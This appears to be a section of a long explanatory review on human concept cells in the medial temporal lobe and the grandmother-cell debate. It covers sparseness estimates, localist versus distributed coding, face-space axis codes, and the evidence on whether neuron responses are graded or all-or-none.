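Magyar and Collins distinguish unresponsive cells from silent ones. An unresponsive cell fires spikes that the software detects, but it never passes the threshold for a response. A silent cell fires no detectable spikes, so it is not included in the data. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that a tetrode, a probe made of four wires, has 120 to 140 neurons within range in one part of the hippocampus. Researchers usually identify one to five units per electrode.

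Thorpe suggests that a neuron that becomes very selective may stop firing almost completely when its preferred stimulus is absent. If so, many of the missing neurons could be silent concept cells for things the researchers did not show.

This possibility weakens the hit-rate argument. Collins and Jin estimate, from the number of neurons within range of the wires, that there are about 30 neurons for each one researchers detect. They also assume that a unit contains about two neurons on average, because many units are mixtures. The 42 units of an average session would then represent about 2,500 neurons. If each neuron responded to exactly one of 20,000 things, 88 pictures would activate about 11 neurons. That is more than the 7.9 responsive units researchers found, so the hit rate alone would no longer rule out one-concept cells.

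To correct for mixtures, Magyar and Collins treated two thirds of the units as pairs of neurons, which lowered the sparseness of the ultra-sparse group from 0.1 to 0.06 percent. If silent neurons bring the total to ten for every neuron detected, that figure falls by roughly another factor of ten. The number of concepts per cell also depends on how many concepts a person has. Magyar and Collins think 10,000 to 30,000 is much too low, and the total could be in the hundreds of thousands or millions if it includes memories of individual events.

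The table shows how many concepts each ultra-sparse cell would respond to under different assumptions.

| Neurons for each detected neuron | 20,000 concepts | 100,000 concepts | 1 million concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no silent cells) | 12 | 60 | 600 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |

A value below 1 means that some cells would not respond to any of the concepts. The values in the table range from less than one concept per cell to several hundred. We can't tell from the recordings which value is right, because they don't give us the number of silent cells or the number of concepts.

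The factor of 30 is probably the less reliable of the two. It comes from comparing the range of a tetrode with the number of units recorded in patients on micro-wires, a different kind of electrode. It also assumes that silent neurons are healthy and would fire to the right stimulus. The known selective neurons are not completely silent at other times. In Rey and colleagues' recordings, one unit responded selectively to a picture of George Harrison, but only 15 percent of its spikes were part of that response. The software could probably have detected this unit even if the patient had never seen the picture. Researchers would have missed quieter neurons, so we can't tell from such examples how many there are.

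Another uncertainty concerns what a picture activates. The calculations so far assume that each picture brings one concept to mind. Magyar and Collins point out that a picture of Jennifer Aniston may also activate memories of a television series and of particular scenes in it. They therefore write

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

If a person has 20,000 concepts and a cell responds to 0.06 percent of stimuli, the number of concepts the cell responds to multiplied by the number each picture activates is 12. The cell might respond to 12 concepts, with each picture activating one, or it might be dedicated to a single concept, with each picture activating 12. With a million concepts, the product is 600, and a cell could be dedicated to one concept only if each picture activated hundreds of them.

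### How few active cells identify a concept?

A cell that responds to 20 concepts can still be informative. Suppose an observer knows exactly which of 20,000 concepts activate each cell. When a cell with a sparseness of 0.1 percent fires, the observer can rule out all but about 20 concepts. If a second cell fires, and its concepts are unrelated to those of the first, each wrong candidate has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of activating it as well. That leaves about 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 wrong candidates, so the observer can be almost certain of the concept.

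| Sparseness of each cell | Wrong candidates after one active cell | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 0.54% | 108 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 2.6% | 520 | 14 | 0.4 |

Even among the less selective cells, a few are enough to identify a concept. Four would leave about 0.01 wrong candidates on average. Being able to read a concept from two or three active cells is therefore not evidence that those cells are dedicated to it, because a distributed code that is sparse enough also allows this.

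Real cells will do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because some would fire by chance and their preferences may not be independent. If every cell that responded to Aniston also responded to the rest of the cast of *Friends*, adding more such cells would never help tell the actors apart. There is a hint of dependence in the 2006 data, where an average of 4.1 percent of pictures activated two or more units at once, compared with the 2.2 percent predicted by the one-sparseness model. Waydo and colleagues judged this to be good agreement, given how much the sessions varied. Collins and Jin agree that the varying number of units, from 18 to 74 per session, could explain the difference, but add that a few neighbouring neurons that always fire together could also explain it.

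An observer can identify a concept from a handful of active cells, but usually not from a handful chosen at random, because few or none of those will be active. In an average session in 2006, about 72 of the 88 pictures activated none of the 42 units. If 0.1 percent of cells respond to a given concept, researchers would have to record about 2,000 cells to expect two active ones.

### Why other measures give higher figures

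Quian Quiroga and Kreiman's proposal to replace labels such as "localist" and "distributed" with a measure of sparseness raises the question of which measure to use. Some researchers report a sparseness of about 30 percent for neurons that also seem quite selective. Much of the gap comes from their definition, which the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls developed. It uses a neuron's full firing rates instead of a threshold:

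Treves-Rolls sparseness = (mean firing rate)² / mean of the squared firing rates

Both means are taken over all the stimuli. If a neuron fires at one fixed rate to some stimuli and is silent for the rest, this measure equals the fraction of stimuli it responds to. For example, if a neuron fires at 10 spikes a second to one picture in 100 and not at all to the other 99, its mean rate is 0.1 and the mean of its squared rates is 1. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives 0.01, or 1 percent.

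The two measures differ as soon as the neuron has some background activity. Suppose the same neuron fires at 1 spike a second to each of the other 99 pictures. Its mean rate is now 1.09 and its mean squared rate is 1.99, so its Treves-Rolls sparseness is 60 percent. An observer could still easily pick out the one strong response, and a suitable threshold would still give 1 percent. Magyar and Collins show that when strong responses are rare enough, the Treves-Rolls figure depends almost entirely on how much the background rate varies between stimuli, so it contains almost no information about the strong responses.

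Differences between the cells also matter. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) studied macaque neurons that responded mainly to faces, using 23 faces and 45 other images. Waydo and colleagues give the average sparseness from that study as about 33 percent. Neurons chosen because they respond to faces should respond to many pictures in such a set, whichever measure the researchers used. But cells in the macaque hippocampus that respond to places the animal looks at have a similar figure, 34 percent, so the brain region can't explain all of the difference from the human recordings.

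A threshold also has drawbacks, since it discards everything a neuron does below it. Rolls et al. (1997) found that the responses of neurons in the monkey visual cortex are especially variable at intermediate and high firing rates, so a high rate is not necessarily a more reliable signal than a low one. Magyar and Collins themselves consider a threshold much less sensible for neurons that fire steadily and change their rate only slightly. It suits the concept cells in patients better because these are usually quiet and then fire strongly.

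A third kind of measure asks how many neurons help a computer model identify the stimulus. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* applies it to 721 neurons in 24 people. It defines sparseness as the share of neurons that contribute nothing to the model, so a larger share means a sparser code. In the study's preprint, that share was only between 19 and 28 percent for each of five visual categories, and the study concludes that the neurons encode categories in a distributed way.

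This result is compatible with a sparseness below 1 percent for individual people and places. A category contains many individuals, so cells that are very selective for different animals could all help identify the category "animal". The model can also use small changes in spike timing that would never pass a threshold of 5 standard deviations.

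## Is a concept cell a grandmother cell?

Zimmer (2009) reported in Discover magazine that most neuroscientists think grandmother cells don't exist. The recordings do not settle the matter, because in a short session a cell that responds to 20 of the 20,000 things a patient knows usually looks the same as a cell that responds to only one. The term "grandmother cell" also has several definitions, and a concept cell may meet one but not another.

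### Pontifical, gnostic and cardinal cells

In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested that consciousness belongs to one central "pontifical" cell, which all the other cells influence. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, counts this idea among the precursors of the grandmother cell. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected James's proposal in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells.

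The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski worked out a more detailed theory in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells at later stages of the visual system are more selective about shape and less sensitive to its exact position. Konorski supposed that this continues until single cells, which he called gnostic units, respond to a particular face, hand or place. He explained agnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise certain kinds of things after brain damage, by supposing that the gnostic units for each kind lie together in one area. Gross and his colleagues later found neurons that responded selectively to hands and faces in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway, and Konorski took them as confirmation. But even the most selective face cells usually fire to several faces, more strongly to some than others.

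Lettvin did not know of Konorski's theory when he told his story. In the full version, the surgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to the patient's mother and removes them all. The patient remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but has no concept of his own mother. The original grandmother cell therefore had thousands of copies, so the objection that one cell's death would erase the concept does not apply. Gross adds that these copies would all have the same response properties.

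In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that one cell could not represent every aspect of something a person sees. He proposed that a small number of cells represent it together, and he called them "cardinal" cells because there are more cardinals than popes. By then the grandmother cell was becoming a standard example of a bad theory. When the Aniston recordings appeared, Connor wrote in *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell* (2005) that "No one wants to be accused of believing in grandmother cells."

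### Responding to two things and coding for one

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended the idea of grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He defined a localist code as one in which each unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing others. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes this definition, which also requires that an observer can interpret the unit's output on its own.

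The unit may still respond to other things. In the reading model that Plaut and McClelland discuss, the unit for "blue" responds weakly to "blur", but the unit for "blur" is more active, so the model can still identify the word. Bowers describes grandmother cells in the same way in his 2017 blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. Each responds most strongly to one familiar category and less strongly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the cell fires above some threshold. He would therefore expect a neuron for Oprah Winfrey to respond weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

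This defence is reasonable for weak responses but fails for strong ones. Suppose a cell identifies Aniston whenever it fires more than 10 spikes a second, and it fires at 15 to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Then either the patient mistakes Kudrow for Aniston, or the patient's brain uses other cells to tell them apart, in which case the first cell doesn't identify Aniston by itself. Bowers's theory can therefore be tested, but only if researchers have an independent way to find the threshold. Otherwise they could set it just above every unwanted response, and no recording could count against the theory.

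The day after finding the Aniston unit, the team showed the same patient many more pictures related to Aniston, and the unit also fired to Kudrow. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch describe this in Scientific American, along with a neuron that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda and another that fired to two basketball players. They conclude that when a concept cell responds to more than one concept, the concepts tend to be closely related.

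Bowers's account predicts that a cell's additional responses will be to related things, but the Kudrow result supports this less than it seems to, because researchers who mostly show pictures related to Aniston will mostly find additional responses to such pictures. The single unit from 2005 that fired to the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple also fired to Aniston with Brad Pitt. Similarity might explain its responses to the two buildings, but it is hard to see how it could explain the response to the two actors.

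The Scientific American article distinguishes two versions of the grandmother-cell hypothesis. In the extreme version, only one neuron responds to each concept. The article rejects this because researchers would have almost no chance of finding the only Aniston neuron among billions. In the weaker version, many neurons respond to each concept, and each of them responds to nothing else. The article calls this plausible but very difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove, since no experiment can test every concept. One could also save the hypothesis by saying that a neuron that responds to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow stands for "the two blond women from Friends". Quian Quiroga and his co-authors think this makes the question one of semantics.

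A cell's label can be tested only if researchers fix it in advance instead of changing it after every new response. For example, a cell for the two blond women should respond about equally to new photographs of either actress. If it always responds more strongly to Aniston, the broader label is wrong.

In their reply to Bowers, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman doubt that the whole brain uses one code. They think it may use distributed codes in primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. Bowers could accept this, since the reading model also has several layers and only the top one is localist for words. Using information theory, Collins and Jin similarly find that a grandmother-cell code can be efficient, but that other cells must represent the input in a distributed way. Finding a distributed code in one part of the brain is therefore not evidence against grandmother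 cells in another.

### Activity and knowledge

In their 2010 reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland accept his distinction between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for, but they think he draws the wrong conclusion from it. Bowers never defines "codes for". In their view, it most plausibly refers to the system's knowledge of a thing. Knowledge lies in the connections between units, while recordings show only activity.

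Their reading model shows how the two can differ. When it reads "time", four units in its letter layer become active, and each is also active for many other words.

If someone deleted the word unit for "time", the printed word would still activate the same four letter units, and an observer could still identify the word from those units alone. Units for similar words such as "tile" would still become partly active. But the model would no longer treat "time" as a word, because that knowledge lay in the deleted unit's connections. If knowledge in a brain were localized in this way, activity would still spread over several units at more than one level, but removing one unit would remove only one piece of knowledge.

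A unit could fire to a single face because of thousands of earlier connections that also help the system recognise other faces. Most of the knowledge behind its selective response would then be distributed. So a very selective response is not evidence for localized knowledge unless researchers also know something about the connections or about what happens when the unit is missing.

Plaut and McClelland use the distinction between activity and knowledge to explain one of Bowers's odder claims. He denies that the letter layer represents words in a distributed way, because he thinks a distributed representation of words should support the same functions as the word units. This is false as a claim about activity, since different stages of a system do different jobs, but it makes sense as a claim about knowledge, because the letter layer alone isn't enough to determine whether "time" is a word.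 The two sides agree about how this model works but disagree about which part of it to call a "representation".

Plaut and McClelland also object that much of Bowers's evidence comes from outside the visual system. His hypothesis concerns the visual recognition of faces, words and objects, so the hippocampal cells that respond to one person do not bear on it directly. The evidence from the visual system is weaker. Plaut and McClelland cite a 1992 study by Young and Yamane, who found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to faces that the researchers did not show, or to some detail that only one of the 27 faces had. A localist who says that the other 849 neurons code for faces not shown has to allow the first possibility.

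### How many cells, and how similar the things

Bowers distinguishes three kinds of distributed code. In dense coding, many units are active for each thing, and each unit responds to unrelated things. In coarse coding, many units are also active, but each responds to similar things. In sparse coding, few units are active, but each responds to unrelated things.

Plaut and McClelland replace this list with two scales. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that a thing activates, which earlier sections called the activity ratio. Perplexity is the degree to which the things that activate a neuron are unrelated. They call a neuron multiplex if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron "polysemantic". A code can be both sparse and multiplex. In the rodent hippocampus, for example, a neuron may fire when the animal is in one place in one box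 and in a quite different place in a very similar box.

Setting out the two scales as a table shows a combination that Bowers's list omits.

| | Each unit responds to similar things | Each unit responds to unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| Many units active for each thing | Coarse coding | Dense coding |
| Few units active for each thing | No name in Bowers's list | Sparse coding |

The most important case for concept cells is a neuron that responds to a few related people or characters. One recorded neuron fired to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, and another fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. A grandmother cell could show the same pattern if it responded to its own person and, more weakly, to a few similar people. The distributed code that best matches these recordings is therefore also the one that most resembles a localist code.

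Bowers treats dense coding as a core claim of parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of modelling to which Plaut and McClelland belong, and argues that selective neurons therefore count against its theories. Plaut and McClelland answer that PDP models learn their own representations, and that the task determines how sparse these become. A network tends to develop denser codes when similar inputs need similar outputs, because sharing units helps it generalise. It tends towards sparser codes when similar inputs need different outputs, as with faces and words, because sharing units would cause confusion. A PDP model might therefore develop selective units without anyone building them in. If so, finding such units in the brain doesn't favour Bowers's theory over theirs. Recordings from neurons can't settle whether PDP was ever committed to dense coding, but researchers can test the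 claim about tasks by training networks.

### A tulip and a piece of toast

Plaut and McClelland consider one problem more serious than any of these. A theory that gives each thing its own unit has to specify what counts as one thing, and they think no localist can do so. A grandmother is an easy case because she is one person whom her grandchild sees many times. Their harder examples are one of the tulips in a vase on McClelland's dining table and a piece of toast they imagine Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. Bowers saw that piece of toast only once, so he could not have recognised it using a cell that had already learned to respond to it. He must have relied on his experience of other toast.

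Pieces of toast differ in the kind of bread, how brown they are and what someone has spread on them. A localist can say that one unit stands for all of them, just as the unit for "time" stands for every printed copy of the word. The localist could add units for some varieties, but each unit would still group together some pieces that a person sometimes needs to tell apart. The localist could instead store every piece of toast on its own unit and recognise a new piece through the combined activity of the existing units. Plaut and McClelland point out that this gives up the localist theory, because many units would then share the knowledge used to recognise one object.

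In a distributed code, similar things have overlapping patterns of activity, and experience can change how much they overlap. The patterns for two slices of toast can be mostly the same but differ in the part that represents how brown each slice is. The boundaries between things therefore don't have to be set in advance.

Bowers quotes his 2010 answer that his theory needs units only for classes of familiar things that a person can identify. On this view, McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise he may have a unit for tulips in general, while cells at lower levels of the visual system account for how vivid and particular this one looks.

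This answers the worry about numbers, since nobody needs a cell for every slice of toast. It answers the worry about distinctions less completely. Suppose a person who has only a general toast unit learns that very dark toast tastes bitter. If the new fact were attached to the toast unit alone, the person would expect all toast to taste bitter. It must attach to a new unit for dark toast or to a pattern that includes lower-level cells. If the brain uses the pattern, some of the person's knowledge about a familiar thing is distributed. If it creates a new unit every time a distinction becomes useful, Bowers's theory can still be right. The question is now about learning rather than definitions, and researchers could study it by recording from the same cells before and after someone learns such a distinction.

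### Faces the monkeys had never met

In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao published *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, which many readers thought ruled out grandmother cells in visual cortex. They recorded from face patches, areas of the monkey visual system where most neurons prefer faces. They described each face by its position in a "face space" with 50 dimensions. Some dimensions describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others describe the texture of the face after differences in shape are removed.

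Each cell's response turned out to be close to a weighted sum of these numbers. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) gives the formula as

r = c · f + c₀

where r is the response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is the list of weights, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, which is the direction in face space along which its response changes fastest.

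An invented two-dimensional space shows why such a cell cannot identify a face on its own. Cell 1 has weights of 3 and 1, cell 2 has weights of 1 and −1, and both have a constant of 10.

| Face | Position in the space | Response of cell 1 | Response of cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 16 | 12 |
| B | (1, 3) | 16 | 8 |
| C | (0, 6) | 16 | 4 |

Cell 1 responds identically to three different faces, and would respond the same way to infinitely many other positions in the space. Cell 2 also responds identically to a set of faces, but the set is different, so the two responses together determine the exact position. In a space with 50 dimensions, this takes at least 50 such cells. Chang and Tsao used the combined responses of about 200.

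If a cell follows this formula, it is not a grandmother cell, whatever threshold one chooses. Bowers does not deny this, but he objects that the monkeys were looking at human faces they did not know, whereas the grandmother-cell theory is about how the brain identifies familiar things. He also rejects an argument Tsao made in an interview, that the brain cannot have a special cell for each of the six billion people on Earth, because his theory requires cells only for the people someone knows. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, extend the objection to other studies that used unfamiliar stimuli. They suggest measuring how selective grandmother cells are in models that contain them, and comparing those cells with neurons that respond to stimuli the subject can identify.

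Bowers is right about the scope of the evidence. People can tell two strangers apart at first sight, so even a brain that used grandmother cells would need another code for new faces, and Chang and Tsao may have found that code. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary that shares the study's title, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, dispute Chang and Tsao's claim to have deciphered the code for recognising individuals. They also call the single-face neuron a straw man that the field never seriously considered, but Bowers names himself, Simon Thorpe and Mike Page as researchers who do take it seriously.

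According to the 2024 study, earlier work had examined the axis code only for unfamiliar faces, so the study tested monkeys with familiar faces as well. The cells' responses to familiar faces still varied widely from face to face, so both familiarity and identity affected them. Later in the response, the population represented familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones. Familiarity therefore changes the code, as Bowers suspected it might. But the study describes a change in the pattern across many cells, with no sign that individual cells in these areas become dedicated to individual faces. A localist can still argue that grandmother cells exist further along the pathway.

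*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that face cells in macaques can change axis within a single response. They first respond to faces along an axis similar to the one they use for other objects, which helps to detect that a face is present, then switch to a different axis about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. A researcher who gave such a cell one label based on its average firing would miss the change. This makes it harder to meet the requirement that an observer can interpret a single unit's output, though a cell could still be dedicated to one face in the later part of its response.

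### Which disputes could data settle?

Some of the disagreement is about what "grandmother cell" means, so even recording from every neuron in the brain would not settle it. *An extension of the localist representation theory* counts a cell that responds to animals in general as a grandmother cell, because it represents an abstract idea. Max Coltheart, a psychologist who commented on Bowers's post, excludes such cells because a grandmother is one person, not a category. By his definition, a cell for any category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell. Bowers uses "category" for both people and kinds of things.

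Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that some neurons may respond only to a person's grandmother but argue that these neurons have little or no effect on recognising her. They report that a network performed as well without category-specific units as with them, and they know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognise just one face or object.

The network result shows that the remaining units contained enough information, but the brain may not use that information in the same way. The absence of patients like Lettvin's is even weaker evidence. If thousands of copies of a cell are scattered among cells for other people, a stroke or an injury will never remove all the copies and spare the other cells, so we would not expect to see such a patient even if Lettvin's theory were true.

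### An observation that would separate the two codes

The most useful factual question is whether two cells that respond to the same person also respond alike to everything else. Gross required copies of a cell to have the same response properties, so in a localist code with many copies, two Aniston cells should have the same second-strongest stimulus, the same third-strongest and so on. In a distributed code, each cell takes part in its own set of patterns, so one Aniston cell might also fire to Kudrow and another to a bridge in Lisbon.

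The table compares the predictions for a distributed code in which each cell responds to 0.1 percent of 20,000 concepts and different cells' preferences are unrelated apart from Aniston.

| Observation | Localist code with many copies | Very sparse distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Other things that activate two Aniston cells | The same things for both, more weakly than Aniston | About 19 things for each cell, with almost no overlap |
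| Deleting every cell that fires strongly to Aniston | Aniston is lost and nothing else | Aniston is lost, and any other concept loses about 0.1 percent of its cells |

Lettvin's operation would hardly distinguish the two codes. Deleting one unit could distinguish them in the six-unit example because every unit mattered. With a billion cells, Aniston and an unrelated concept would each activate a million and share only about a thousand, so removing every Aniston cell would cause no noticeable damage to the other concept. The patient would appear to have had a localist code. Comparing what the cells respond to is therefore a better test than removing them.

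Suitable pairs of cells probably exist. In the 2006 data, about 4 percent of pictures activated two or more units, which is three or four pictures in an average session. Finding each cell's other preferences would be difficult. If each cell responds to 19 other concepts among 20,000, researchers would need to show about 1,000 random concepts on average to find one. Testing 3,000 would reveal at least one for each cell about nine times in ten. Showing all 3,000 six times each, for one second at a time, would take five hours without breaks. The researchers would have to follow both cells the whole time and be sure that neither recording mixed signals from two neurons.

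Small differences in their inputs could give copies of a cell different weak responses, so a localist might reply that copies need not be perfect. Bowers's own description limits this defence because it requires each cell to respond most strongly to one category. If both cells help the patient identify Aniston but one fires more strongly to the bridge than to her, that cell can't be an imperfect copy of an Aniston cell. It can't be dedicated to the bridge either, because the patient's brain also uses it to recognise Aniston.

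## Are the responses all-or-none or graded?

Comparing two Aniston cells by their second- and third-strongest stimuli makes sense only if concept cells respond at several strengths. If a cell's response is all-or-none, every stimulus that triggers it produces the same response, so the cell has no second-strongest stimulus. Researchers disagree about whether responses are all-or-none or graded, partly because they have tested the cells with different kinds of pictures and different thresholds for a response.

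### Switches and tuning curves

In the all-or-none model, a cell fires at full strength when its concept comes to mind and otherwise stays at its usual low rate. In the graded model, a cell has a tuning curve, meaning its response weakens as a stimulus gets further from the cell's preferred point in some space. That space may represent meanings, where Jennifer Aniston is close to Lisa Kudrow and far from a bridge, or visual features, where photographs that look alike are close regardless of what they show.

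A simple tuning curve has the formula

response = exp(−d² / 2w²)

where d is the distance from the preferred point, w is the width of the curve, and the response is a fraction of the cell's maximum. The table compares three invented cells. Two have tuning curves, and the third is a switch that is on for everything within a distance of 0.25.

| Distance from the preferred point | Wide curve (w = 0.2) | Narrow curve (w = 0.05) | Switch |
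|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | 0 |

Suppose that all three cells prefer Aniston. If researchers test them with Aniston and unrelated celebrities, all at a distance of 0.8 or more from her, each cell responds fully to Aniston and hardly at all to the others. Researchers can detect the wide curve only if they add near neighbours, such as her co-stars. The narrow curve is even harder to detect, because it looks like a switch unless some stimuli are closer than 0.2.

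Different photographs of Aniston occupy the same point in a space of meanings, so a cell tuned to meaning should respond equally to all of them, as an all-or-none cell would. A cell tuned to visual features should respond more strongly to the photographs that look more like its preferred image.

### Thirty showings of each picture

Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, repeated the 2009 design of three pictures, a written name and a spoken name, but presented each stimulus 30 times instead of six. They recorded 450 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients. For each session they chose three to five people or things that had produced a response during screening. Thirty-five units responded to a total of 47 identities. One hippocampal unit's firing rate rose from 3.65 to 14.19 spikes a second in response to pictures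 and names of the actor Jackie Chan.

To compare two stimuli, the researchers took the difference between the unit's median responses, then shuffled the stimulus labels across trials 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. They did the same for latency, the delay before the response began. The table gives the percentage of pairs that differed significantly, counting only pairs in which both stimuli produced a response. The last row comes from an earlier experiment in which 37 units responded to pictures of different but associated people or things.

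| Pair of stimuli | Different strength | Different latency |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of the same person | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |
| Pictures of two associated people or things | 14% | 19% |

A computer model used to identify the picture from the spikes in a single showing gave a similar result, doing better than chance for only seven of the 35 units. For one unit that responded to three pictures of the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, the model was right 30 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But for 33 of the 35 units, the model could distinguish stimuli that showed or named a person the unit responded to from the other stimuli. Rey and colleagues call the code nearly binary. They think names and pictures produce different responses because they reach the MTL through very different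 parts of the cortex.

This is good evidence against tuning to visual features in most of these cells. It is weaker evidence against tuning to meaning, which also predicts equal responses to different pictures of one person. A session with three to five identities would rarely include one close in meaning to the cell's preferred identity, so even a cell with the wide curve in the table could have looked all-or-none.

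The pairs of associated people are a better test, and the responses to the two people differed in strength in only 14 percent of pairs. But the comparison included only pairs in which both pictures had passed the response threshold, so it left out the weakest responses. It could also miss smaller differences. The Jackie Chan unit's responses had a standard deviation of 5.66 spikes a second. If that was the variation from one showing to the next, a comparison based on thirty showings would usually detect a difference of half the response but miss a difference of a quarter.

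Rey and colleagues checked whether their threshold had created the binary pattern. When they lowered it from 5 to 4 standard deviations above baseline for pictured people who had already triggered a response, the number of responses rose from 134 to 159, but the conclusions stayed the same. Most stimuli showing other people produced no increase in firing, so there was no large group of weak responses just below the threshold.

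### One hundred pictures in ten categories

In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues suspected that strict response criteria had led earlier studies to overestimate how common all-or-none responses are. They showed 25 patients the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, clothes and musical instruments. Each picture appeared ten times, and the patients pressed a key to say whether it showed something natural or man-made.

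Of the 4,917 units, 785 responded to at least one picture. In the hippocampus, 57 percent of responsive units responded to exactly one picture, compared with 54 percent in the entorhinal cortex, 43 percent in the amygdala and 35 percent in the parahippocampal cortex. When a unit responded to several pictures, the pictures often came from the same category.

The researchers then analysed every unit, whether or not it had passed the response test. For each picture, they listed how far each unit's firing had moved from its baseline, then measured how strongly the lists for different pictures correlated. In all four regions of the MTL, lists for pictures from the same category correlated more strongly than lists for pictures from different categories. This held even when they used only the units that had not responded to anything.

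A classifier trained on half the pictures in each category assigned the other half to the right categories far more often than chance. A classifier trained to name individual pictures confused pictures from the same category more often than pictures from different ones.

One unit responded most strongly to clothes, but its fifth-strongest response, to a picture of a denim jacket, narrowly failed the response test. Reber and colleagues think that many such failures are real but weak responses, and that MTL neurons have "semantic tuning curves". Some units may have responded only weakly because none of the 100 pictures was close to their preferred concept.

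The population analysis can't show how strong these weak responses are. If each of 1,000 units shifts its firing by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and their noise is independent, the combined shift is about 3 standard deviations (0.1 × √1,000). A classifier could use that combined shift even if no single unit had a recognisable tuning curve. The analysis does show that researchers lose information when they treat everything below the threshold as noise.

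*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* (2015) reports much broader responses. The 432 neurons studied in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded 26 percent of the objects on average. In the hippocampus, 28 percent of the neurons encoded several objects and 18 percent encoded only one. The figures for the amygdala were 30 and 19 percent. The objects that a typical neuron encoded came from several categories, so a narrow tuning curve in a space of meanings would explain this result no better than an all-or-none switch.

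The 2015 study used a single viewing session because repeated viewing may make neurons more selective. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that concept cells respond to their concepts from the first trial of an experiment, so repetition does not create the preferred response. But it might weaken a cell's responses to other things. Researchers could test this by comparing the same neurons' responses to early and late showings.

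### Meaning or appearance?

Pictures from the same category often look alike as well as having related meanings. Reber and colleagues compared their pictures using four measures of physical similarity, and none reproduced the categories. But such simple measures can miss resemblances that matter to a visual system, such as the typical shape of a bird.

Cao (2025) described "feature neurons" in the human amygdala and hippocampus that respond to groups of similar-looking faces, regardless of who the people are or whether the patient knows them. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, using data from 3,173 neurons across four experiments.

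In one experiment, 15 patients saw 500 photographs from 50 categories. The researchers passed each photograph through ResNet, an artificial network for recognising objects, and used the activations in a late layer to describe how it looked. They compressed these descriptions into a two-dimensional map that places similar photographs close together. They then smoothed each neuron's responses over the map and looked for a region where the response was stronger than in 1,000 versions with shuffled labels.

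Of 874 neurons, 89 (10 percent) had such a region, which covered between 1.75 and 9.64 percent of the map. The average region contained about 22 photographs from five or six categories. Only 3.2 percent of the neurons, no more than expected by chance, had responses that changed steadily along an axis, as those of face cells in monkeys do.

This "region-based" code differs from both an all-or-none response to one concept and a tuning curve over meanings. A neuron could fire equally to everything in its region or most strongly at the centre, so the responses may or may not be graded. The method excludes very selective cells, because a region had to cover more than 2.5 percent of the part of the map that contained photographs. The smallest regions are therefore weak evidence of how narrow a neuron's tuning can be.

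Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticise the study of faces for showing each face only once and setting the threshold for a response at only 2 standard deviations above baseline, so many responses could be false positives. They also note that the regions had irregular shapes, with weak responses inside and strong ones outside. Neurons that responded to a single person did so after 438 milliseconds on average, much longer than the brain needs to process a picture's visual features. Finally, they argue that relationships between the people, rather than visual similarity, might explain the results.

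Some of these objections also apply to the study of objects, which used one showing per photograph in its main analysis. If 5 percent of the neurons tested would have a region by chance, the level the researchers use for axis coding, about 44 of the 89 neurons could be false positives.

Tests with new pictures suggest that some of the regions are real. Cao and colleagues used one set of photographs to find the regions of 22 neurons, then predicted that each neuron would respond more strongly to photographs from another set that fell inside its region than to those that fell outside. The prediction was correct on average, but the effect was small and barely significant in a one-sided test (P = 0.04).

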